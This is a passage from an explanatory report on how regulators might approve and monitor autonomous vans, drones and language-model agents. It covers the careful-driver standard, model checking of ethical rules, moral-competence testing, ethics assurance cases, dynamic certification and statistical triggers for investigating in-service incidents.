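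The department considered three other principles and left them out. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implicit in the rest, and it preferred to deal elsewhere with cyber resilience and explainability (the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did). The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a separate summary of responses to the 2025 call for evidence, records that 61% of those who answered agreed with this approach and 26% did not. Most of those who disagreed wanted to add cyber resilience, explainability or both. Some argued that people can't trust a vehicle whose behaviour nobody can explain, and that leaving out explainability could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions.

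They have a point, because a minister can hardly judge whether a van responds to hazards in a "contextually appropriate" way, as the third principle asks, without some account of how the van chooses. Another part of the law could reasonably deal with explainability, but the consultation doesn't identify a document that covers it, as it does for cyber security. The department also left seat belts, passenger wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with investigators to other parts of the regime, where it can impose conditions on companies.

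The draft doesn't set a numerical target either, such as requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department's reasons were that British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, that collision records vary in quality between police forces, and that the results would arrive after the minister had already decided.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a decision as of early December. Parliament must approve the final statement, and the department expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

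### Does the yardstick answer the moral question?

Regulators have good reasons to compare software with a careful human. The department points out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Participants in six public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could readily describe what such a driver does. An authority can check for those behaviours before release, when the vehicles have driven too few miles to be judged by their crashes. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and the department fears that creating one would make Britain's rules differ from the UN's and delay vehicles that could save lives.

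It also cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. These figures suggest that a fleet can improve safety for several vulnerable groups at once and so avoid the trade-off that Koopman and Widen imagined. As the department notes, however, they come from one company in another country.

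Critics who responded to the call for evidence thought the standard too low. Some said it would amount to accepting the current number of deaths on British roads, and that people hold machines to a higher moral standard than human drivers. Others noted that the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless driving, so there is no absolute standard for careful driving either.

The competent and careful driver standard does settle some moral questions, including the one about the van. Investigators found that a human driver who swerved like that would have been at fault, so a competent and careful driver would not have done it. Negligence law has long used a similar comparison, with what a reasonable person would have done. The comparison draws on much shared morality that nobody has managed to write down, which is an advantage over using a crash rate alone. But in a negligence case,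 a court usually makes the comparison after hearing from both sides about a particular event. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer makes it first, for situations that have not happened yet, and the authority reviews the result.

Whether the software passes also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The ten thousand vans described earlier would cause about 50 injuries a year through wrongful swerves, compared with about 100 under ordinary human drivers. Suppose careful and competent drivers would cause only 25. The fleet would then pass the EU's comparison, at least for this kind of harm and if "manually driven" means driven by ordinary people, but it would fail the UN and British standard. If better software reduced the number to 20, the fleet would meet that standard too, even if all 20 victims were motorcyclists. A single figure for overall safety would not reveal that pattern,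 but Britain's sixth principle would give the minister a reason to object to it.

The careful-driver standard gives little guidance where careful drivers have no settled practice. If the van had no room to brake, one careful driver might have held the lane and another might have swerved, and few people would blame either. A manufacturer could compare its software with either driver and claim to have met the standard. In choosing a policy for such cases, the manufacturer makes a moral choice that it can present as ordinary good driving. An authority could reveal that choice by asking the manufacturer to state the policy and defend it in the safety case.

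The Law Commissions saw that the choice of standard was not purely technical. They had consulted on three versions: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions therefore recommended that the law require a minister to set and publish the standard. People who object to the standard could then question the minister, but they couldn't learn from it how a particular manufacturer has applied it to two riders and a solid white line.

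## Can moral judgment be tested before approval?

To find out how an autonomous van decides whether to cross a solid white line to avoid two riders, an authority can read the manufacturer's explanation, test the software in difficult situations or inspect the software's reasoning. Inspection can be the most thorough method, but only if the developers have put the software's moral choices where an assessor can find them.

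### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast physical control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules for normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer takes over when something exceptional happens and no rule fits, or when obeying a rule might be worse than breaking it. It holds general principles, often ranked by priority, and corresponds to what pilots call airmanship.

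In a van built this way, the reactions layer would steer and brake, the rules layer would forbid crossing a solid line, and the principles layer would determine whether a cyclist in the road justified crossing it. The van that hit the motorcyclist did not have these separate layers, so an assessor would have found no statement of when it would cross the line. With them, the assessor could read the principles, ask who chose their order, and check that no other part of the software can authorise a crossing.

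The division also helps an assessor find out why a system acted. Suppose two cars break the speed limit, one because it has stored the wrong limit and the other because speeding up briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. A bystander would see no difference, but the first car needs a repair and the second may have done the right thing. An assessor can tell them apart if the software reasons with explicit beliefs and goals.

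Some machines need very little in the top (principles) layer. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch off when it gets stuck. A personal assistant program needs more, because it should override privacy rules and call an ambulance if its user seems to be unconscious. Automated trading systems could use a principles layer to suspend normal trading in a market crash, but Fisher and colleagues don't expect them to have one, because the systems trade too fast.

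Fisher and colleagues call their scheme a framework rather than an architecture, partly because real software need not be divided the same way. This makes the scheme widely applicable, but an assessor loses most of its benefit when the software is divided differently.

### Examining software like a candidate

Fisher and colleagues' idea of starting from the human licence also helps settle what each layer should do. Developers would ask what examiners test, what examiners take for granted, which laws apply, when breaking those laws is justified, and what assumptions about the user are built into the machine's controls. Each answer becomes a requirement with its own kind of check. Developers can demonstrate the machine's physical skill in simulation, and its knowledge of the rules in scenarios where the software has to apply them. If the software represents its ethical priorities explicitly,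 developers can verify them directly. Otherwise they have to fall back on scenarios designed to present ethical challenges.

The question about justified rule-breaking makes moral judgment most explicit, because answering it requires someone to say which rules are absolute, which outcomes are worse than others, and what justifies an exception. For example, a drone that must crash into either a pile of rubbish or the car parked beside it should hit the rubbish, and its developers might treat any harm to a person as worse than any damage to property.

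Mary Cummings has made a related proposal to adapt human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. According to UMTRI (2015), a transport research institute at the University of Michigan, most driving tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and driving skill. The eyesight test has an obvious equivalent in software. In 2018 Cummings told congressional staff that driverless cars' sensors still couldn't reliably identify others on the road (Duke Today, 2018). But none of the three parts tests moral judgment, which examiners could assume an adult had.

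Military licensing considers a pilot's judgment but hardly tests it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a thesis on naval aviation, describes the qualification of military pilots as largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified trusts that pilot to decide well when something goes wrong. Of everything a human licence covers, this decision-making is closest to moral judgment, and it has the least testing that certifiers of autonomous systems could copy.

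Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. They may well be right, but the trust could be misplaced. People who hear that a van has passed its driving test may assume it has the ordinary decency of most people who pass, which the test doesn't measure. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who wants a driving test for autonomous vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that it would keep poor performers off the road, but that no test could prevent all crashes.

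### Eight situations for one drone

Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that should tell air traffic control and leave its permitted zone rather than crash on people. Its decision is simple enough to check completely. Suppose the decision depends on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the drone is failing, whether there are people below, and whether it can reach empty ground outside the zone. These make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

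| Failing? | People below? | Empty ground in reach outside? | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Stay in the zone and carry on |
| No | No | Yes | Stay in the zone and carry on |
| No | Yes | No | Stay in the zone and carry on |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stay in the zone and carry on |
| Yes | No | No | Land below, inside the zone |
| Yes | No | Yes | Land below, inside the zone |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stay in the zone, tell air traffic control, and come down where the fewest people are at risk |
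| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tell air traffic control, leave the zone and land on the empty ground |

The original example doesn't cover the seventh case, in which the drone can't avoid people at all. The action given here is one plausible answer, but choosing it means taking a side on whether machines should protect the larger group, a question German law leaves open. Writing out the cases forces somebody to notice the missing decision and make it before the drone flies.

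A program called a model checker can then run the drone's decision software through every case. A pass proves that the drone will leave its zone if, and only if, it is failing, has people below and can reach empty ground, and that it will always alert air traffic control when it leaves. Suppose a programmer forgot the condition about people, so that the drone left its zone whenever it was failing and could reach empty ground. It would still act correctly in seven of the eight cases. A tester who tried four cases at random would miss the mistake half the time, but the model checker would find it and show the steps that led to it.

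Real systems have far more than three conditions. Twenty would make 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can still check, but each new condition doubles the number, and the checker must also track how conditions change over time. Fisher and colleagues accept that nobody can yet exhaustively check most systems of realistic industrial size. The method suits a small decision-making component better than a whole vehicle, which is another reason to separate the layers.

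### A correct rule and a false belief

If the drone's sensors are wrong 2% of the time about whether people are below, then in 1,000 emergencies with people below and empty ground in reach, the software will treat the ground below as empty about 20 times. It will then follow the rule for a failing drone with no people below, and come down on the people. The proof still holds, because it covers only what the drone does with the information it has, not whether that information is true. If the sensors are also wrong 2% of the time, independently, about the ground outside the zone, the drone will have both facts right in 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of these emergencies, and will do the wrong thing in about 40 of the 1,000.

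*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proved that its software chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". Most research on ethical software has focused much more on the choice than on the beliefs behind it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main systems of this kind and found that the case studies either supplied the facts in a convenient form or worked them out in very simple ways. An early system for vetoing unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons assumed that the weapon could tell its targets apart accurately, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

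Engineers can include the uncertainty in what they check. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) does this for an unmanned aircraft, using small simulations to estimate the numbers and then probabilistic model checking. With this method, an authority could require, for example, that a failing drone with somewhere safe to land come down on people in fewer than 1% of cases. The drone described here would not meet this limit. But the result depends on the 2% figure, and sensors that achieve it over dry fields in daylight may do worse over a wet car park at dusk.

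The drone's designers could also program it to act as if people are below unless it calculates that the ground is almost certainly clear. It would then hit fewer people, but it would leave its zone without good reason more often and might stray into the path of other aircraft. The required level of certainty is also a moral choice, although it may look like a technical setting in the software.

### What a proof about ethics covers

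The software that Dennis and colleagues verified was designed for exceptional situations. The developers assumed that earlier testing had covered the ethics of normal flight. When something went wrong, a planning program proposed several courses of action and labelled each with the ethical principles it would violate. A second program then ranked the plans by a fixed policy and chose the least bad one. This second program was a "rational agent", meaning it reasoned with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions.

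*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the test case, an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing. Its policy ranked harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft, and damaging property. The aircraft might have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines overhead, and a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available places and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. The policy was fairly crude. It ranked the road and the power lines equally because both put property at risk, although a pilot would probably prefer one.

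The checker examines the program itself, so the proof does not rest on a simplified copy. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the checker works on the agent's code before the agent runs it, so checking doesn't slow the system down. Engineers could also translate the properties they prove into ordinary language, so that an authority's lawyers or members of the public could see what the proof covers.

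An authority therefore gets very strong evidence, but only that the software follows its stated priorities for every input in the model. This suits systems with a small, explicit set of rules and a limited range of situations. Charisi and colleagues similarly note that developers can verify coded ethics in general before use, because they choose the theory in advance and it does not change, but that it works best where they can predict what decisions will arise. A drone inspecting pipelines fits that description much better than a van driving in a city.

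### The house that would not evacuate

A system can follow its ethical rules perfectly and still do something absurd. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home they helped program, which was supposed to evacuate people in a fire. Its rules came from the principle of double effect, an old doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one.

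The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. In a fire at night, the house would have to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The total value was 9, so the evacuation was worthwhile. But the rules forbade the plan because the lights were both a bad consequence and the means of escape, so the house would not evacuate people.

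The principle was programmed correctly, but the developers hadn't fully grasped what it implied, and at first they couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the electricity used as a side effect of having the lights on, so that it is no longer part of the escape route. Many people would have approved the original rules after reading them, so Dennis and Fisher reject the idea that a system must be correct once the people affected have approved its values.

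They recommend two kinds of check. One tests whether the software follows its ethical theory, and the other tests whether the theory gives the right answer in situations where people know what that answer is, such as a house fire. The objection requires the second kind, which can expose a bad rule but can't show that a rule is right in general, because somebody has to choose the situations and supply the answers.

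People often disagree about the right answers to moral questions. Fisher and colleagues say that regulators face the challenge of getting governments, manufacturers and the public to agree on what is ethical, or at least on which behaviour is clearly ethical, clearly unethical or still in dispute. Even agreement on those three categories would let an examiner fail an autonomous van for clearly unethical choices and record its policy on disputed ones without grading it.

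### Software without a rule to read

The van that hit the motorcyclist had learned its behaviour, so there was no ranking for a model checker to examine. Dennis and Fisher accept that formal proof may not currently be possible for systems that learn their ethics entirely from data. Any guarantees would be probabilistic and rest on strong assumptions.

One response is to add a separate program, which researchers call an ethical governor, that can veto the learned software's proposals. A governor for the van might allow it to cross a solid line only when the other lane is clear, and a model checker could prove that it always enforced this rule. But the governor relies on the van's learned perception, so it would have blocked the swerve only if the van had detected the motorcycle in time. It also has to decide in a fraction of a second, and a governor that can only veto is no help if every plan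 it receives is bad.

Some systems learn what their users value but store what they learn as explicit rules. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever its rules changed, and raise a warning if it had learned something contrary to ordinary ethics. This might suit a robot that cares for one person at home, because its developers couldn't know that person's wishes in advance.

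Scenario tests work on any software, because the tester only needs to see what it does. They can show that the software behaved acceptably in the situations tried, but not that it always will. Suppose an autonomous van makes an unacceptable choice in 1% of difficult encounters. Its chance of passing 300 of them, picked at random, is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Passing all 300 is therefore fairly reassuring if they resemble what the van will meet on the road, but much less so if its maker has seen them in advance.

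Writing scenarios with moral content is harder still. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer. Small changes in how a dilemma is described can also change people's judgments about it, as Dennis and Fisher note, so a test may partly measure the effect of its wording. Testing is more difficult when the software keeps learning. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), a report for the US Department of Defense, concluded that comprehensive testing of such systems is impractical or impossible, and examined licensing based on accumulated evidence instead.

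### Moral competence in language models

Unlike the van, large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots and many software agents, can produce reasons for their choices in plain words. An assessor can read those reasons, but even good moral reasoning from a model may not have guided what it did.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. The difference matters to a certifier because a model that has only memorised good answers may fail in a new situation. According to UAB, one co-author's university, Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale.

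Haas and colleagues identify two other difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and a model used around the world serves people with different values. They recommend combining tests for signs of competence with tests designed to expose its absence. For instance, a tester might change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes.

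Most existing tests of moral judgment focus mainly on whether a model's verdicts match human ones, according to *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar). *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that the tests often use ready-made stories that point out the moral issue, and don't properly check whether the model notices that it needs more information. Its method scores five abilities: spotting the morally relevant facts, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising what information is missing.

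The first and last of these matter most for an agent at work. For example, an agent arranging hospital appointments might receive a long message about dates and rooms, with a single line saying that the patient hasn't yet agreed to the operation. Nothing marks that line as a moral issue. A competent human clerk would stop and ask, but an exam that presented the case as a question about consent would not test whether the agent would do the same.

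Researchers disagree about how well current models do. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is optimistic. It tested eight models by adding morally irrelevant changes to cases and asking the models to pick out the relevant features. The changes affected the number of features the models listed more than the moral content of the lists. This is encouraging evidence of stability, though a model could also overlook the same important fact every time.

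*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment with any set of values. It proposes testing for structural conditions that any competent moral reasoner should meet, without first deciding which values are correct. Such tests would avoid some of the disagreement about ethics, but a model could pass them and still have terrible values.

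One such condition is transitivity, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses as a test of moral competence. A model that puts honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above obedience, should also put honesty above obedience. The emergency-landing software met this condition because its developers had written down a single ranking. If a language model's preferences are circular, it has no ranking for an authority to approve, whatever its developer says its priorities are.

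An authority can't yet set a pass mark for these tests. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions. A developer could therefore submit whichever result looked best. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A weaker sense without those requirements is probably enough for approval, since a patient mainly needs the agent to notice the missing consent. Whether the agent cares about the patient matters more for deciding if it can be blamed.

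### Arguing that a system is acceptable

All of these methods examine how a system chooses, but an authority also has to decide whether people should have to share their streets with it. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety case to this question. Its template, PRAISE, helps a developer build a structured argument that using a system for a particular purpose in a particular place would be ethically acceptable. Under the paper's definition, a use is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

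The argument has parts on benefit, harm, human autonomy and justice, with transparency supporting all four. The developer lists who benefits, who bears the remaining risks and whose freedom the system restricts, and the part on justice compares the three lists. In the paper's imagined robotaxi service, no group may bear risk without benefiting, and people who bear risk for little benefit must receive more benefit or compensation. The service must also not entrench inequalities, for example by leaving poorer residents with a longer journey to affordable transport.

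Applying this to the vans would raise questions that a model checker cannot. Motorcyclists who don't order parcels might face a new danger from the fleet and get no benefit. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that if the company couldn't change that, it shouldn't deploy the vans, however reliably they followed their rules.

In the last step, specialists and representatives of those affected adjust the plan until all of them can reasonably accept it. They use a version of the reflective equilibrium method that Burton and colleagues proposed for the design stage. An independent person, such as an ethicist, is there to stop the richest or loudest party from taking over. This handles moral disagreement better than leaving the choice to a programmer, because the people at risk take part. But if a cyclists' group still objected at the end, someone would have to decide whether it had a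 good reason or was just being stubborn.

An ethics assurance case can cover any kind of system, even one that nobody can inspect, because it draws on any available evidence. A proof about a governor, a set of scenario results and a survey of local residents could all support different parts of the same argument. The case provides reasons that others can challenge, which is weaker than a proof but covers far more. Porter and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real system, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure things such as psychological harm or lost autonomy. Their research centre has since built the pattern into a wider method for AI safety cases called BIG, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation.

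Porter and colleagues leave responsibility out of the pattern because they think it is complex enough to need its own argument, which they expect others to connect to theirs. Until someone supplies that argument, a company could make a good case for its vans without naming anyone responsible for a swerve.

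## How can an approval be kept under review once the system is in use?

Even when a company argues well for its vans before release, much of its argument is a prediction about how they will behave on streets they haven't driven on yet. An authority can check that prediction only by monitoring the vans in service, which may take years for rare harms.

### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far an automated fleet must drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate has an e^(−1.09n) chance of driving n hundred million miles without a death, which falls to 5% when n is about 2.75. So a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier.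 A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is almost the required distance, but Waymo could cover it only by putting the cars into service first. The calculation also assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The robotaxi didn't cause the crash, but the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

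Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Over the same 270 million miles, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a strong record on ordinary crashes, but an authority can learn much less from it about how the cars handle moral conflicts, some of which may be rarer than fatal crashes.

Multiplying the average distance between events by three gives a quick estimate of the distance needed. In the earlier example, careful drivers would injure someone with a wrongful swerve about once every 20 million miles, so the vans would need 60 million miles without such an injury to show that they are no worse. For a conflict that leads to harm once in a billion miles, they would need three billion, which is six years of driving for all ten thousand vans. If in the fourth year the company changed how the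 software makes these choices, the earlier miles would provide little evidence about the new version.

### Four changes to the certificate

Kusnirakova and Buhnova found that half of the 14 standards they examined had no provision for software updates. They propose five changes to certification as directions for research, and leave many practical details open, including who would run most of the schemes. Four of the changes concern what a certificate says and when it is valid.

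One way to keep an approval under review is to check the certificate's validity continuously. In the paper's example, a car with a valid certificate starts behaving suspiciously. A check might reveal that the car was never certified for its current situation, or that it lacks an update fixing a security flaw. Other vehicles could then treat it with caution. But a hacked car could report a software version that it doesn't have. Even an accurate report could mislead, since the latest update may have introduced a fault, such as making a van cross solid lines too readily.

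Another proposal links the certificate to the vehicle's reputation, a score based on what other vehicles report about its behaviour. If the score fell, other vehicles would trust it less, and a serious drop could lead to suspension or loss of the certificate. The reports could expose a faulty update that a review of documents had missed. However, a company could game the system by having its vehicles praise one another or report a rival's. Even without cheating, the score could reward the wrong conduct, because cars send reports and most cyclists don't. A van that never delayed a car but squeezed past cyclists might earn an excellent score.

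Kusnirakova and Buhnova would also replace the yes-or-no certificate with a scale. The scale might show how many software updates a vehicle has installed, or how long ago an authority last verified it. These are easy to measure, but neither is a good measure of how well the vehicle behaves. A company could release trivial updates to improve its grade, or combine several large changes into one update if updates counted against it. Someone would still have to decide which grade is too low for the road, and Kusnirakova and Buhnova don't say who.

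The fourth change would make a certificate valid only for certain activities. Two cars exchanging weather data need little trust in each other, but if they drive close together to save fuel, each relies on the other to brake safely. Before starting an activity, the vehicle would check whether both certificates cover it. This check depends heavily on how the maker defines the activity. A van approved for "residential streets" might treat the road outside a school at closing time as one of them.

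### Ethical Digital Identities

The remaining proposal is to assess a system's ethics much as authorities already assess its safety or environmental impact. For this, Kusnirakova and Buhnova draw on *The Concept of Ethical Digital Identities* (2022) by Cioroaica, Buhnova and colleagues, which proposed giving each digital product a signed file that stays with it throughout its life and records the evidence for and against trusting it.

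Business and ethics experts would first write scenarios that test what the provider, the user and their surroundings stand to gain from the product. Members of the public would work through the scenarios for pay, as people do small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A "Virtual Commission" of ethical observers, who might include psychologists, sociologists and neurologists, would evaluate the social gains and accredit the product. The product's file would collect supporting evidence from successful scenarios and counter-evidence from cases in which a component proved untrustworthy.

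The paper is mainly about products that manipulate people, such as a hacked suspension system that imitates a rough road and provokes the driver into taking a risk. A van with nobody aboard is a less natural fit, but the commission could ask cyclists and motorcyclists to judge how it behaves around them and add their objections to the file.

A company could game such a process by influencing the choice of scenarios to avoid awkward ones, and people paid by the task have a reason to finish quickly. The file would present its evidence in a visual form that psychologists and designers had chosen because it is easy to absorb, which could also make weak evidence look convincing. A digital signature can show who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the commission judged well. Cioroaica and colleagues recognise that attackers might target or manipulate the commission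 itself, and leave its protection to future research.

When Kusnirakova and Buhnova published the idea, nobody had tried it on a real product, and they don't explain how a bad ethical record would affect a vehicle's certificate. Its most useful feature is probably the requirement to keep counter-evidence in the same file as the successes. An authority could adopt that requirement without the rest of the scheme.

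### Approving a use in a place

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) offers a more developed alternative. It proposes certifying particular combinations of use and context instead of the system as a whole, and revising the list as evidence comes in. The authority might first approve the vans for parcel delivery on one-way streets. It would add two-lane streets later, and could remove them again.

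Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone is more likely to lose its connection in a city than in a suburb. Suppose it does so on one suburban flight in 1,000 and one city flight in 50, and that a robot is underneath in one of every 100 forced landings. The drone would then land on a robot once in 100,000 suburban flights, but once in 5,000 city flights. An authority might approve the drone for the suburb but not for the city until the designers changed the rule so that it landed on flat roofs.

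Testing has three stages. Early testing takes place in a laboratory or a simulation, where design changes are still cheap. In transitional testing, engineers use detailed simulations or a controlled site, such as an industrial park, to put the system in difficult situations and find its limits. Confirmatory testing takes place in real service under close monitoring, which the authority reduces as it learns how the system behaves. A system can also move back a stage.

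Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses under careful supervision and later for wider ones. They accept that regulators can't simply copy the procedure for software. They don't discuss one difference, which is that patients in a drug trial consent to take part, while a motorcyclist who meets a van during confirmatory testing does not.

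Confirmatory testing also checks a system's values, which bear directly on its moral judgments. Bakirtzis and colleagues observe that in many apparent failures the system works properly but follows different values from those its users expect, and that this often emerges only when untrained people start using it. It therefore seems a little unfair of Kusnirakova and Buhnova to say that earlier proposals, including this one, deal only with safety and security. But Bakirtzis and colleagues look for a mismatch with the values of users. A delivery van's users are the company and its customers, who may be happy with a van that arrives early because it takes risks around motorcyclists.

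*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey of mathematical techniques for checking such systems, says that dynamic certification "terminates yet starts again" whenever the surroundings change. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) adds that the repeated modelling and testing leave a record of decisions. That record would help answer one of the motorcyclist's questions, because it would show who had allowed the van onto a two-lane street and on what evidence.

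### A machine that checks its own limits

An authority can't monitor every van all the time, but a van can monitor itself. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes self-certification, in which a system checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator approved it, and acts if it isn't. Despite the name, the system doesn't renew its own certificate.

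To monitor itself, the software needs a safety model, which describes the system's safety limits, and a self model, which describes the system's parts and what each should be doing. For example, if a sensor should send 20 readings a second but sends only 10, the software can flag the sensor as faulty, warn the operator and rely on other sensors. A sensor that sends 20 wrong readings a second is harder to detect.

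The paper describes a drone that must report its status to the ground at least once a second. Its health monitor finds that the antenna is damaged. A separate safety monitor infers that the drone can no longer send the required reports and alerts the decision-making software. The software checks whether the antenna has lost only its ability to receive, in which case the drone is still within its limits. If not, the software looks for another way to send the reports and, as a last resort, makes an emergency landing.

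This would give Kusnirakova and Buhnova's continuous validity check a working mechanism, at least for technical faults. It depends on someone turning the approval documents into precise limits that software can monitor. Fisher and colleagues planned to do this by hand at first, because safety cases are long and informal. A limit that nobody wrote down won't be in the model. A self-check would have found nothing wrong with the van that hit the motorcyclist, because the van had no technical fault and no limit covered how much danger it could create for one rider to save another.

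### What regulators have adopted

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 rely on in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting evidence of how an approved driving system behaves after it enters use. Manufacturers must tell the authorities about significant safety events, according to Inside Global Tech. UN News adds that each manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life cycle.

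Monitoring matters more under these rules than under older ones, which relied more on fixed tests. If the authority misses a mistake in a safety case, monitoring may be the only way to find it.

The rules list the occurrences that manufacturers must report. The draft guidance on reporting, summarised in UNECE's documents, covers templates for short-term and periodic reports, what is confidential, and what authorities may publish. It also includes advice on safety performance indicators, measurements that can give early warning of trouble, such as how often a vehicle brakes hard. Experts were still working on how to turn incidents into new test scenarios. The European Commission proposed in April 2026 that the text make clear how monitoring connects to analysis and software updates.

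The EU's approval rules already require manufacturers to document that a driverless system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. The United States could still decide that it can't write the new global rules into its own law, but it would have to give the World Forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

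The UN system is much clearer than the academic proposals about who does the work. The manufacturer collects the data, and the authority receives the reports. But the manufacturer might game the system, because it sees an event first and decides how to describe it. A van that forces a cyclist onto the pavement might appear in a report as a routine avoidance manoeuvre.

### When eighteen events are too many

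An authority that receives these reports has to decide when a bad year is bad enough to act on. Suppose the vans' safety case predicts ten serious events a year, and eighteen occur. If events happen independently and the prediction is right, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events occur. The chance of at least eighteen is

1 − (the sum of e^(−10) × 10^k / k! for k from 0 to 17) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%.

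The authority could have chosen eighteen in advance as the trigger for an investigation. A lower trigger catches more real problems but raises more false alarms:

| Events that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 10 | Chance of catching a fleet whose true rate is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 8.3% | 90% |
| 18 or more | 1.4% | 70% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 53% |

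With a trigger of eighteen, a fleet that had become twice as dangerous as predicted would go undetected in three years out of ten. Choosing the trigger is partly a moral decision, because it sets how much extra risk the public bears before anyone investigates.

The chance that the vans are as safe as predicted depends on how common dangerous fleets are, so it can't be read directly from the 1.4%. Suppose 1,000 fleets are each predicted to have ten events, but 100 of them are really twice as dangerous. About 70 of those and 13 of the others will reach eighteen events, so most of the alarms are genuine. If only ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, about seven of those and 14 of the others will reach eighteen, so two thirds of the alarms are false.

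So the authority may infer that the true rate is probably higher than ten. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.7 to 28.4 events a year, which includes both a trivial increase and a near tripling. The authority can't yet infer that the software is defective, because the vans may have driven further than planned, one icy morning may have caused five of the events, or the company may have become better at detecting events. Eighteen events are enough reason for the authority to demand the details and perhaps to restrict the vans in the meantime, particularly if several events look alike.

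The result also depends on the prediction, which a manufacturer may base on its own version of the competent and careful driver. A proposed addition to the UN guidance says manufacturers should take care when selecting and interpreting data about human drivers. If the company had justified a prediction of 14 events instead of ten, the chance of at least eighteen would be about 17%, and few regulators would follow it up. An authority should therefore agree the expected number before the vans go into service, when nobody knows which figure will suit them.

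### A freeway ban and an acne prescription

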